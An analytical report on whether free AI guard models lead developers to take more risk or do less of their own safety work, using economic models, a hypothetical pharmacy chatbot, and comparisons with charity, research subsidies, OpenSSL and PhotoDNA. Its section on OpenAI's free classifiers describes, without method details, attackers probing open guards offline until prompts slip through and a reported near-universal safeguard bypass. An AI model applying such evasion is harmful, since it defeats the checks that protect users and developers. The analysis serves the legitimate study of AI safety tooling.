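In an example with k = 1, the developer deploys nothing when S is 1, so disaster is impossible. When S is 2, it chooses a capability of 1 and survives with a probability of 0.61. When safety work doubles again, to S = 4, it chooses a capability of 3 and the probability falls to 0.47. Had it stayed at 1, the probability would have risen to 0.78. The developer understands the danger but chooses 3 because its expected payoff is 1.89 there, compared with 1.56 at 1.

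In Trammell's explanation, safety work lets the developer add capability without adding risk. If S doubles, the developer can double C and be exactly as safe as before. When k is zero, the developer doubles C, and its chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work outsiders do. When k is positive, it more than doubles C, so its chance of survival falls. The developer is cautious because it could lose what it already has, but this matters less as the gains from capability grow. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer would rather have the disaster than do without the system.

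Trammell's running example is an AI laboratory that risks an existential catastrophe, but he notes that the same formula could describe anyone who deploys a product with some chance of a fixed bad outcome. For the pharmacy, that outcome might be a poisoning that closes the business.

If outside help arrives after the developer has fixed the system's capability, more safety work simply makes the system safer. A guard released the week after the pharmacy launches its chatbot would protect customers at least until the pharmacy plans the next version.

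### When there is little left to gain

In the model, the developer can gain without limit from more capability. Trammell considers this unrealistic because, beyond some point, more capability costs more than it brings in. The next table applies his formula with k = 1, first without a limit and then with useful capability capped at 3.

| Outside safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Chance of survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival, ceiling of 3 |
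|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it gains nothing from taking more risk, so all further safety work reduces danger. Trammell doubts that real developers would stop compensating so abruptly and expects them to keep compensating a little even near the ceiling.

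Trammell illustrates the pattern with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of crashes, because they made flying worthwhile. Once people were flying in large numbers, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly, since this would perhaps have made tickets only slightly cheaper. However, the early rise is in the total number of crashes, while the later fall is in crashes per flight. The example therefore supports Trammell's point about limited gains better than it shows a single measure of risk rising and then falling.

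How much extra risk developers take when given free safety tools depends largely on how much safety concerns are holding them back. In May 2024 Trammell guessed that these concerns were not constraining AI laboratories much, so risk compensation would be weak, but he expected this to change as systems became more capable and more dangerous. Some developers of ordinary products do hold back. Many teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues have agents that take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A company that trusted a new safety tool could raise that limit to fifty, but whether it would want to depends on the work. An agent that sorts invoices may finish in six steps anyway, while one that negotiates with suppliers might earn much more if it could work longer without intervention.

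### Competition between developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to take more risk when it feels protected. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore how this happens. Its model uses a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But each company can also trade safety for higher performance, and it will be tempted to do so if performance wins customers from its rivals. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, competition can erase the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

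This doesn't happen when companies are already at what the group calls a performance boundary, where further performance gains are prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce risk. They may therefore help most in an industry that cares little about safety, because its companies have already pushed performance as far as they can. Among companies that are somewhat careful, a small improvement may encourage recklessness, and only a large one is sure to help.

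Modeling Cooperation and Trammell differ on how often safety work increases overall risk. Trammell expects an increase whenever a developer has something to lose and is far from its ceiling, although he thinks that in practice developers usually offset only part of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase highly unlikely in practice, partly because the safety improvement would have to work at every level of performance. Trammell's formula assumes that it does, since doubling S always allows twice the capability at the same risk. Free guards mostly don't work this way. A filter for threats and hate speech does almost nothing to make it safer for the pharmacy's chatbot to issue refunds, so a manager who understood the filter would have no reason to grant that permission because of it.

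Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a related question about cheaper computing. In their model, companies racing to build an AI system buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. Safety s and performance p are

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ) and p = B·X_p^β

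where X_s and X_p are the computing spent on each, A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly each kind of spending pays off. The number θ is how strongly performance undermines safety. The value of s gives the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical companies, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β, and cheaper computing does so only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, making the threshold 1, and each company doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by about 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. The researchers tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, so these findings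 are patterns in the model's results, not mathematical proofs.

Unlike computing, a free guard can't directly make a chatbot more capable, but it can save money and staff time that the developer then spends on new features. If a pharmacy moves its chatbot reviewer to building a refund system, it both cuts its own safety work and increases its risk. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make disaster very unlikely, because that company gets far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead. A free tool doesn't create such a lead, because every rival can download it.

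### Evidence from roads and racetracks

Sam Peltzman published the classic study of risk compensation in 1975. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept in HIV prevention, US regulators had issued 29 vehicle safety standards in 1968, on features such as seat belts. Peltzman reasoned that drivers whose cars were safer than they needed would trade some of that safety for more intense driving, and he concluded that they had largely offset the improvements. *Give PrEP a chance* states that his results have since been proven wrong.

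Trammell acknowledges that many studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, have found little or no compensation. He still thinks the effect is real, because drivers would obviously be more careful if steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. He adds that compensation may take a long time to appear, because drivers have to learn that their cars are safer, for instance by seeing fewer friends injured. Both points are reasonable, but we can't infer from either how much people respond to a measure as modest as a seat belt. The possible delay also makes the theory hard to disprove unless someone specifies in advance how long it should be.

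Trammell considers the evidence for a large effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). Even a large effect can leave drivers safer, if the extra risk they take offsets only part of the added protection. Racing is also close to the ideal setting for compensation, because going slightly faster may win a race but saves a commuter only a minute. Trammell's own explanation is that racing drivers are much further than ordinary drivers from the point where extra risk stops being worthwhile.

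Studies of other kinds of protection differ on whether it leads people to take more risk. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and others in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that the shorter distance offset at most part of the mask's protection.

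Comparing protected people with unprotected ones can easily mislead. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists*, which covers Taiwan from 2011 to 2016, found that riders without helmets were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed, and took this as a sign that helmets don't encourage risk. But cautious people may be more willing to wear helmets, and they might still ride a little faster with one than without. Comparing developers who use free guards with those who don't would have the same problem.

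In general, people can deliberately take more risk in response to protection only if they notice the protection, gain something from the extra risk, and are free to take it. A speed limit or a cautious boss may prevent them from taking it. Developers usually notice a guard because they have to install it, but a company that rents a closed model may never learn which filters its provider runs.

One experiment suggests that people can also take more risk without any calculation. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted participants with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, even though they believed the helmet was only a mount and it couldn't have protected them from anything in the test. If something similar happens in software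 teams, a guard might make a team bolder about hazards the guard doesn't filter. However, this extrapolates a long way from a laboratory result about individuals, since companies make many such decisions in meetings.

### Warnings about OpenAI's free classifiers

In November 2025, a week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Nolan reported in Fortune that some experts thought the free tools might give companies a false sense of security (*OpenAI's new safety tools*, 2025). "False sense of security" is Nolan's summary, and none of the experts quoted by name uses the phrase.

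Their main concern was that attackers can download the guards too. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Canadian institute Mila, told Nolan that publishing the models would make it easier to find ways around them and similar safeguards. An attacker with a private copy can, without alerting anyone, try hundreds of thousands of prompts until some get through. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

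Other experts in the same article supported the release. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain but stronger defences in the long run, and thought the guards would probably help small companies that couldn't train their own. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the models of competition, argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway. He said he and his colleagues had recently come across a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thought free guards were still useful against less determined people. If he is right, the pharmacy can reasonably rely on the guard to stop a bored teenager, but not someone determined to extract customers' records.

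John Thickstun of Cornell University warned that industry-wide adoption of OpenAI's standards may cut short wider investigation of what safety requires in different sectors. This concern is closer to crowding out than to false security, since a company could know exactly how accurate its guard is and still stop asking which harms matter to its customers.

OpenAI's representatives referred Nolan to the company's announcement and technical report. In the announcement, OpenAI presents classifiers as one layer among several and lets developers decide whether and how to use the verdicts. The technical report, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives results from a hard internal test in which a model had to judge each item correctly under several policies at once. The two free models did this 46.3% and 43.6% of the time, and OpenAI's internal tool did it 52.2% of the time. A developer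 with one simple policy should expect better results, but these figures don't justify complacency.

The report doesn't settle Krueger's concern. Its jailbreak tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, and didn't measure how easily an attacker can trick them into letting forbidden content through. OpenAI also warns that the models' displayed reasoning can include invented material, such as rules that aren't in the developer's policy. An employee who checks a few verdicts by reading the explanations could therefore trust the guard too much.

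### Misplaced confidence and deliberate risk

The warnings are about developers who take more risk because they overestimate their protection, but the developer in Trammell's model takes more risk even with accurate information. A real company could take more risk for both reasons, and we can use his model to estimate how much each contributes.

Suppose again that k is 1 and S is 2, so the developer chooses a capability of 1 and survives with a probability of 0.61. A free tool then doubles S to 4. If the developer knows this, it raises capability to 3 and its probability of survival falls to 0.47. If it wrongly believes that the tool has raised S to 8, it chooses a capability of 7 and thinks its probability of survival is 0.42, when it is actually 0.17. Deliberate compensation therefore lowers the probability from 0.61 to 0.47, and the mistaken belief lowers it further to 0.17.

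Overconfidence doesn't always strengthen compensation, though. Trammell shows that a developer who always believes it has twice its actual protection takes too much risk at every level of S, but safety work still raises or lowers danger in the same circumstances as it would if the developer judged its protection correctly. Compensation becomes stronger when the developer overestimates how much each addition to S helps, as it might after reading an impressive benchmark score.

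The two problems also need different remedies. Publishing a guard's error rates, or measuring them on the developer's own traffic, could correct a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't deter a developer that already knows the rates and considers the risk worthwhile. For that case, Trammell suggests a policy that adds safety work and also caps capability.

None of these sources observed either response among AI developers. Trammell, Jensen and colleagues, and Modeling Cooperation all work from theory, and Nolan reports expert opinion. Trammell suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable systems. In 2024, he knew of no estimates of risk compensation for existential risks.

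Researchers could look for extra risk-taking in the permissions that companies give their AI systems. They could record how many steps an agent may take alone, which tools it can use and how often a person must approve its actions, then check whether these change in the months after a company adopts a guard. To learn whether companies overestimate the guard or take the extra risk knowingly, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of them how often the guard fails on their own traffic. If those companies then tightened permissions more than the others did, at least some of the extra risk had come from misplaced confidence.

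### Tools that reveal danger

Most of this argument applies to tools that protect a system, such as guards. Red-teaming programs and evaluations mainly provide information. Trammell treats communicating risk through evaluations as an alternative to safety work where developers are likely to offset much of that work's benefit by taking more risk. If a free scan gets the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a double dose, the manager may decide to leave medicine questions to the pharmacist. The scan would then have made the pharmacy more cautious, even though it doesn't filter messages. A scan that finds no problems could make the pharmacy less cautious, especially if the standard tests don't mention medicine.

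Among protective tools, Trammell recommends those that make a system safer at the level of capability its developer was going to deploy anyway, but do less for riskier versions. For the pharmacy, one example might be a filter that checks replies about orders against the order database. It would catch wrong delivery dates and refund amounts, but it would give the manager no new reason to let the chatbot advise on medicines. A broad guard advertised as covering "specialised advice" might give the manager such a reason.

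## What happened in other fields when protection or funding was given away?

For decades, economists have measured whether people who get outside help do less of the work themselves, mostly when the help is money. This differs from the research on seat belts and stock-car racing, which tested whether protected people take more risk. A developer with a free guard model receives a finished tool instead of money, and still has to decide how much of its own testing to do. Each field below is only partly comparable to that situation.

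### The public-goods model

The most studied case is charitable giving. A food bank can be a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits from its work, whoever paid. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who each choose how much to give based on what everyone else gives. In the central case, people care about how much the food bank receives in total and how much they have left for themselves, but not about who gave.

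Suppose a giver has income w and everyone else gives R. The giver chooses an amount x to keep and a total G for the food bank, subject to

x + G = w + R

Now the government taxes every giver by t and passes the money to the food bank. If all the givers cut their gifts by t, this person's income is lower by t, but the amount arriving from everyone else, including the government, is higher by t. The right-hand side is unchanged, and so is the person's best choice of x and G. Three neighbours who each gave $30 and now pay a $20 tax will each give $10. The food bank still receives $90, because $60 of public money has displaced $60 of private gifts.

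This doesn't hold if somebody gave less than the tax, because nobody can give a negative amount, or if the money comes from outside the group. If the government instead takes $20 from a fourth neighbour who never gave, the three givers receive help they didn't pay for. They will normally reduce their own gifts by part of the $20, so the food bank's total rises, but by less than $20.

A free safety tool is closer to that second case, because the pharmacy paid no tax to fund Meta's Llama Guard. A pharmacist who owns the business and cares about customers might therefore keep part of the gain as extra safety. A company that only minimises its costs, like the firms in Tsoy's model, would not, because being slightly richer gives it no reason to buy more safety.

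### Andreoni's experiment

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tried to create the best conditions for full crowding out. He put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens a round, to keep or put into a common fund. If a student's two partners each put in three tokens, the student earned the most by also putting in three, and each of them then earned 61 cents. If all three had put in six, each would have earned $1.09. The students played 20 rounds and changed partners every four.

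Other students faced the same payoffs, but two of each student's tokens went into the fund automatically, like a tax. If crowding out were complete, these students would have given two fewer tokens voluntarily and the fund would have received the same amount.

The untaxed students put in 2.78 tokens on average. The taxed students put in 3.35, of which two were compulsory and 1.35 voluntary. The two-token tax therefore reduced voluntary giving by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5% of the tax. In the last round with each set of partners, when students had nothing to gain from encouraging the others, the reduction was 84% of the tax.

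Some of the shortfall from 100% comes from students who would have given very little. Untaxed students gave nothing in about 9% of their choices and one token in about 7%. Raising all of those choices to two tokens would lift the average by about 0.25 tokens, nearly half the difference between the groups. In the same way, a free guard can raise total protection by giving some to a developer that would have had none. But this can't explain the whole result, because taxed students also gave four or more tokens more often, 39% of the time compared with 26%. Andreoni suggests people may enjoy giving, and may give more freely when they know the others must contribute something.

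Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated these conditions in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous* and found almost complete crowding out. The size of the effect therefore isn't settled, even in laboratory experiments.

### The gap between laboratory and field

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined estimates from earlier research and found that about two-thirds showed crowding out and one-third crowding in. An extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent fall in private gifts in experiments, but with an average rise of 6 cents in studies of real donations.

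The laboratory figure is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents, according to de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*. They note that participants in an experiment know exactly what "the government" has contributed, while real donors know very little about the public funding that charities receive. Experiments also involve only a few other givers. De Wit and colleagues conclude that looking for a single crowding-out rate isn't very useful, because so much depends on the setting.

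The field figure has its own problem, because the same event can increase both public and private giving. After an earthquake, the government and private donors both send more money to the Red Cross, even if one partly displaces the other. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, warns that this pushes estimates towards crowding in. A survey of AI developers after a widely reported chatbot failure could have a similar bias, since toolmakers might release more free tools just as developers increase their own testing. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence that government spending reduces private gifts of money or time, but much of the research on real donations has the same problem.

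One reason to take the laboratory figure seriously is that a developer that installs a guard knows about it, just as the students knew about the tax. But a token from the tax is identical to a token from a student, whereas a stock jailbreak prompt can't replace a question about which tablets contain lactose. The 64 cents might therefore be a rough guide to what happens to work that a tool duplicates, but it is of very little use for predicting what happens to work that the tool can't do.

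### Charities that stop raising money

The charity is a better match for the developer than the donor used in the comparison so far, because a charity receives help and then decides how hard to keep working. Its own effort includes fundraising, and researchers have measured how that changes when a charity receives a grant.

In a study of more than 8,000 US charities, Andreoni and Payne found that private gifts fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grant. At least 70% of the fall, and all of it for some types of charity, happened because charities cut back their fundraising. Donors' own reactions explained the rest. In a related study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, gifts fell by close to a dollar for each dollar of grant, and reduced fundraising accounted for 64% of the fall. Canadians who gave directly, rather than through a gala dinner or similar event, gave more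 after a grant, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of the charity's quality.

Andreoni's explanation for the cutbacks is that many charities set a target for the year and stop raising money roughly when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. A developer that wants only enough safety to launch would behave similarly. If a free scan satisfied the manager, it would stop testing, even if another day of testing would prevent more harm than it costs.

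Grants from the UK's National Lottery, by contrast, appeared to crowd in other income. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for grants of over £60,000. A panel scored the applications, and sometimes funded one charity but not another with a similar or even slightly better score. Comparing such charities before and after the decision largely avoids the selection bias that affects surveys of developers' disclosures. The grants raised charities' total income, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the grant. Crowding in was strongest among charities with incomes below £1 million.

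One likely reason for the difference is that lottery applicants usually asked for money to start a distinct new activity. The US grants included support for social services that depend heavily on public money, and those organisations cut their fundraising the most. If the same distinction holds for AI, a guard that takes over a reviewer's daily reading is more likely to displace work than a scanner that a company uses for its first red-teaming exercise. But the lottery charities had already planned a project when they applied, while someone who downloads a scanner may have no plan.

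Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. Most free tools come with no similar condition, but a toolmaker could offer free computing only to developers that add tests of their own.

### Subsidies for company research

Research subsidies go to companies, which resemble AI developers more than donors or charities do. When a government pays for part of a company's research, the company can cut its own research spending, keep it the same, or increase it.

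Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, compared 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies with 251 for tax credits, which reduce a company's tax bill after it has done the research. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results, they found that an extra dollar of either kind of support leads companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money.

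The estimates behind this small average vary widely. Only 8.4% of the subsidy estimates showed crowding out, but many others showed no effect. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that 40 to 45% of estimates in earlier reviews showed either no added research or crowding out. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, also rejected crowding out as the typical result, but found no substantial increase in private spending.

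There is only weak evidence that small firms respond differently from large ones to tax credits and subsidies. Dimos and colleagues estimated the effects in four ways. Tax credits worked slightly less well for small firms in two of the four, and subsidies worked slightly less well for them in one. The other estimates showed no reliable difference. An earlier review had found that tax credits worked better for small firms. These findings don't support a confident prediction that small AI developers would respond differently from large ones.

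The form of support seems to matter more. Tax credits that reward only spending above a previous level or threshold were more strongly associated with extra research in three of the four estimates. These credits give a company a reason to do more research, whereas a general credit also pays for research the company would have done anyway. A free guard resembles the general credit, because a developer gets the same tool whether it expands its own testing or abandons it.

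Even if both crowd out a developer's own spending, a grant also gives it more choice over its tests than a free tool does. Suppose the pharmacy had planned to spend $4,000 on red-teaming and receives a $10,000 grant that must be spent on it. The pharmacy might move its own $4,000 to advertising, but it would still have to spend $10,000 on testing, and could pay someone who knows its medicines. If it instead receives a scanner that would have cost $10,000 to build and moves the $4,000 to advertising, it has only the scanner's stock tests. The pharmacy's own spending falls by $4,000 in both cases, but with the grant it can still buy the tests that matter most for its customers.

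One advantage of a tool over a grant is that nobody can spend it on something else. The pharmacy can divert only the time and money the tool saves.

### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

One example from software security is OpenSSL, a finished tool that is given away. Websites and other services use this code library to encrypt their connections. By 2014 a large part of the web relied on it, while a handful of developers, many of them volunteers, maintained it with little outside funding.

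In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message to check the connection was still alive, and the second computer sent the message back. The code didn't check the length the sender claimed. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive that word followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. The faulty code had been in released versions since 2012, and anyone could read it.

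Varian's total-effort case, in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, helps explain why so many users did so little checking. Suppose the chance that a serious flaw survives is e^(−x), where x is the total amount of checking, and that a flaw would cost each company ten times as much as one unit of checking. A company on its own would check until 10e^(−x) = 1, which gives an x of about 2.3 and leaves a 10% chance of a flaw. If a thousand identical companies share the library, each still has no reason to add more once the total reaches 2.3, so the chance remains 10%. The best total for the group solves 10,000e^(−x) = 1, which gives an x of about 9.2 and leaves a 0.01% chance. More users make checking more valuable to the group but don't increase any single company's incentive to do it.

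When companies differ, Varian finds that the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do none. Heartbleed partly fits this. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found the flaw, but only two years after the flawed code was released. The result can be worse when companies act in turn, because the company with the most at stake may visibly hold back first and leave the work to one with less at stake, which will do less of it.

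In Varian's model, companies know how much checking the others have done. Many users of OpenSSL probably didn't know this, and may have assumed that such a popular library had already been checked thoroughly. Some may not have known that their products contained it.

Heartbleed shows that widely used code doesn't necessarily get checked, but it doesn't measure crowding out. Without OpenSSL, some companies would have bought a commercial library and others would have written their own. Those that wrote their own might have checked their code more carefully, but a thousand home-made encryption libraries would probably have contained many more flaws than one shared library. Companies were sensible to stop writing encryption code, but hardly any of them spent even a small part of the savings on checking the code they used instead. It took a public failure to prompt crowding in. After the flaw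 was disclosed, large technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook pledged money for OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation.

A popular guard model has the same weakness, because a general flaw in it affects everyone who relies on it, but any one user has little reason to pay to find the flaw. A developer's tests of its own product, such as the pharmacy checking its chatbot's answers about lactose, don't benefit others much, and nobody else will run them. We should therefore expect free riding mainly on tests of the shared tool. Flaws in a guard model would also be harder to repair than Heartbleed, which OpenSSL could fix for everyone with one short update. No short update would fix a guard that misses more than half of the harmful replies in some languages.

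Varian's weakest-link case, in which safety depends on whoever does least, fits products with several suppliers. If the cost of safety work varies between parties, adding more of them makes such a system less reliable, because there is a greater chance that at least one will find the work expensive and neglect it. A pharmacy chatbot that combines Meta's guard, OpenAI's model and HubSpot's platform has four parties, including the pharmacy.

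### Free image matching on small platforms

Content moderation offers perhaps the closest parallel to free AI safety tools. Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. The program turns each uploaded image into a numerical fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes the picture or alters its colours, then compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. Microsoft offers the service free to qualifying organisations.

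Nobody seems to have published a count of the moderators, review hours or written policies that small platforms had before and after they adopted the matching tool, so we don't know whether they also added staff and rules or only switched on the tool. The number of images that platforms report to the authorities wouldn't show which happened, because reports can rise once matching starts even if nobody at the company does more work.

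PhotoDNA can't have replaced much fingerprint matching by small platforms, because a forum with three employees could not lawfully collect abuse images to build its own database. It may have replaced some of the time that moderators spent looking for such images by eye. It also creates work, since a platform has to deal with each match, and US law requires it to report apparent abuse material that it knows about. The law doesn't generally require platforms to search for this material, so a small platform that adopts PhotoDNA voluntarily takes on extra duties.

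The risk of crowding out applies to abuse that matching can't find, such as new images, which have no fingerprint on the list, and conversations in which an adult manipulates a child. A platform might reasonably use the tool for known images and move its moderators to these harder cases, which would leave its total effort unchanged and make children safer. Or it might tell its users that it scans for abuse and assign nobody to the harder cases.

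PhotoDNA is a poor guide to AI guards in one respect. A pharmacy's website and a games forum can use the same list of abuse images, because those images are illegal on both, but they need different policies on advice about medicines.

The best measurements come from gifts of money, while the cases that most resemble free AI tools have hardly any measurements at all.

| Field | What was free | Measured effect on own effort | Closeness to free AI tools |
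|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, in experiments | Compulsory contributions to a shared fund | Gifts fell 64 cents per dollar | Low: visible help, but fully interchangeable with own effort |
| Giving, in real life | Government support | Gifts rose 6 cents per dollar on average | Low: donors often don't know about the help |
| US charities | Government grants | Gifts fell about 75 cents per dollar, mostly through reduced fundraising | Medium: an organisation sets its own effort, but receives money |
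| UK charities | Lottery grants, usually for new activities | Pointed to crowding in, especially at small charities | Medium: similar to a first safety project, but with a plan already made |
| Company research | Subsidies and tax credits | Own spending rose about 7.5 cents per dollar | Medium: companies, but they still have to do the work |
| Software security | OpenSSL | Not measured; little checking or funding before Heartbleed | High for testing a shared guard, low for testing one's own product |
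| Content moderation | PhotoDNA | Not measured | High in form, but platforms had little matching of their own to replace |

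## Do laws and customers accept a borrowed tool in place of a developer's own work?

The donors and charities in the earlier studies were mostly free to do nothing. A developer has less choice when a law, contract or customer requires a minimum level of safety, and a free tool may be its cheapest way to comply. How much of its own safety work it can drop depends on what the requirement covers. If the rule applies to the finished product, the developer can count the tool's contribution, but a customer who asks to see the developer's own tests may not accept a downloaded guard model instead.

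### A floor on the finished product

Laufer and colleagues model a provider that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as healthcare. The provider raises safety to β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of c(β₁ − β₀)², so each further step costs more than the last. The product earns r for each unit of final safety, and the specialist keeps a share 1 − δ of that revenue.

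Without a floor, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c of safety, however much the provider has done. Each extra unit of safety earns the same revenue, and its cost depends only on how much the specialist itself has already added. The provider's work is therefore neither a substitute for the specialist's nor a complement to it.

With a floor θ on the finished product, the specialist brings safety to

β₁ = max(θ, β₀ + (1 − δ)r/2c)

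The developer adds just enough safety to meet the required minimum, unless it would have gone further anyway. If complying would cost more than its share of the revenue, it stays out of the market.

Laufer and colleagues don't study free tools, but we can adapt their formula by replacing the provider with a tool. The developer then keeps all the revenue. The table is an illustration, not an estimate, with r and c set to 1 and the floor set to 1.2.

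| Tool's worth | Own work, no floor | Final safety, no floor | Own work, floor of 1.2 | Final safety, floor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays out | No product |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Without a tool, complying would earn the developer 1.2 and cost it 1.44, so it does not enter. A tool worth about 0.105 is just enough to make entry worthwhile. With a tool worth 0.2, the developer enters and does 1.0 of the work itself. As the tool improves from 0.2 to 0.7, the developer cuts its own work by the same amount, so final safety stays at 1.2, which is full crowding out.

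In this model, the developer always does at least the 0.5 it would have done without a legal floor, so the tool displaces only work that the floor had induced. As the tool improves from 0.2 to 0.7, the developer's own work halves to that 0.5. A researcher who saw the drop might wrongly blame the tool for weakening the developer's commitment to safety.

A tool that brings a developer into the market increases its safety work, but it also exposes the public to whatever harm remains at the required level, which wouldn't occur if the product weren't sold. The fixed costs of starting safety work had a different effect, because a developer that couldn't afford them still sold its product, untested.

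Developers respond differently to the same tool depending on how expensive safety work is for them. Suppose c is 0.5 for an experienced developer, 1 for an average one and 2 for a beginner, and all three face the floor of 1.2.

| Tool's worth | Experienced developer's own work | Average developer's own work | Beginner's own work | Total own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | Stays out | Stays out | 1.2 |
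| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Stays out | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Better tools raise the total as long as they keep bringing developers into the market. Once all three developers are in, further improvement only lets some of them do less. Studies could therefore find crowding in with an early, weak tool and crowding out with its much better successor, even if nothing else about the developers had changed.

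All this assumes that the regulator enforces the floor. If the average developer had no tool and expected no inspection, it would launch at a safety level of 0.5 instead of staying out. A tool would then add to its safety without leading it to do any more work.

### When the upstream provider cuts back

The paper's main result concerns a different kind of crowding out, in which the provider relies on the specialist. Suppose that r and both companies' costs are 1, and that the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50.

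A regulator now requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the companies already exceed. The provider can then cut its own safety work to zero, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. The provider's revenue falls only from 0.25 to 0.245, and it saves the 0.0625 it was spending on safety. The specialist goes along because it still makes a profit of about 0.005, down from about 0.19. Final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and compare the provider to someone who sets up a base camp lower on the mountain because the other climber has to reach a certain height anyway.

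In this example, the specialist's own investment nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49, but the product becomes slightly less safe. An official who judged the rule by how much work smaller developers did would consider it a success.

A lower floor can reduce safety more. With the same numbers, the provider gains by stopping its own safety work whenever the floor is above 0.375, so a floor of 0.40 would reduce final safety to 0.40. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the provider would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A floor above 0.50 raises safety, provided both companies stay in the market.

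These figures hold the revenue shares fixed. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example for the 0.49 floor, the companies instead agree on new shares after they learn about the floor. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue and cuts its safety work only from 0.25 to 0.245. Final safety is still 0.49, but the specialist makes no profit. Bargaining greatly changes who does the work and who gets the money, but in this case it doesn't prevent backfiring.

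The paper's theorem covers any version of this game with one specialist and quadratic costs (costs that rise with the square of the work). If both companies receive part of the revenue, some floor below the unregulated level will backfire. The range of such floors is wider when the provider's share is larger. A later version extends the result to companies that invest in both safety and performance, as long as they would have invested in both without regulation.

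They propose setting floors for both companies as a remedy. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company contributes 0.5 and earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Promises to do more couldn't have produced this outcome on their own, because once the provider had invested, the specialist would have gained by going back to adding 0.25. The rule makes both promises believable. A floor on the provider alone does not backfire in their model either, although it may achieve less than floors on both.

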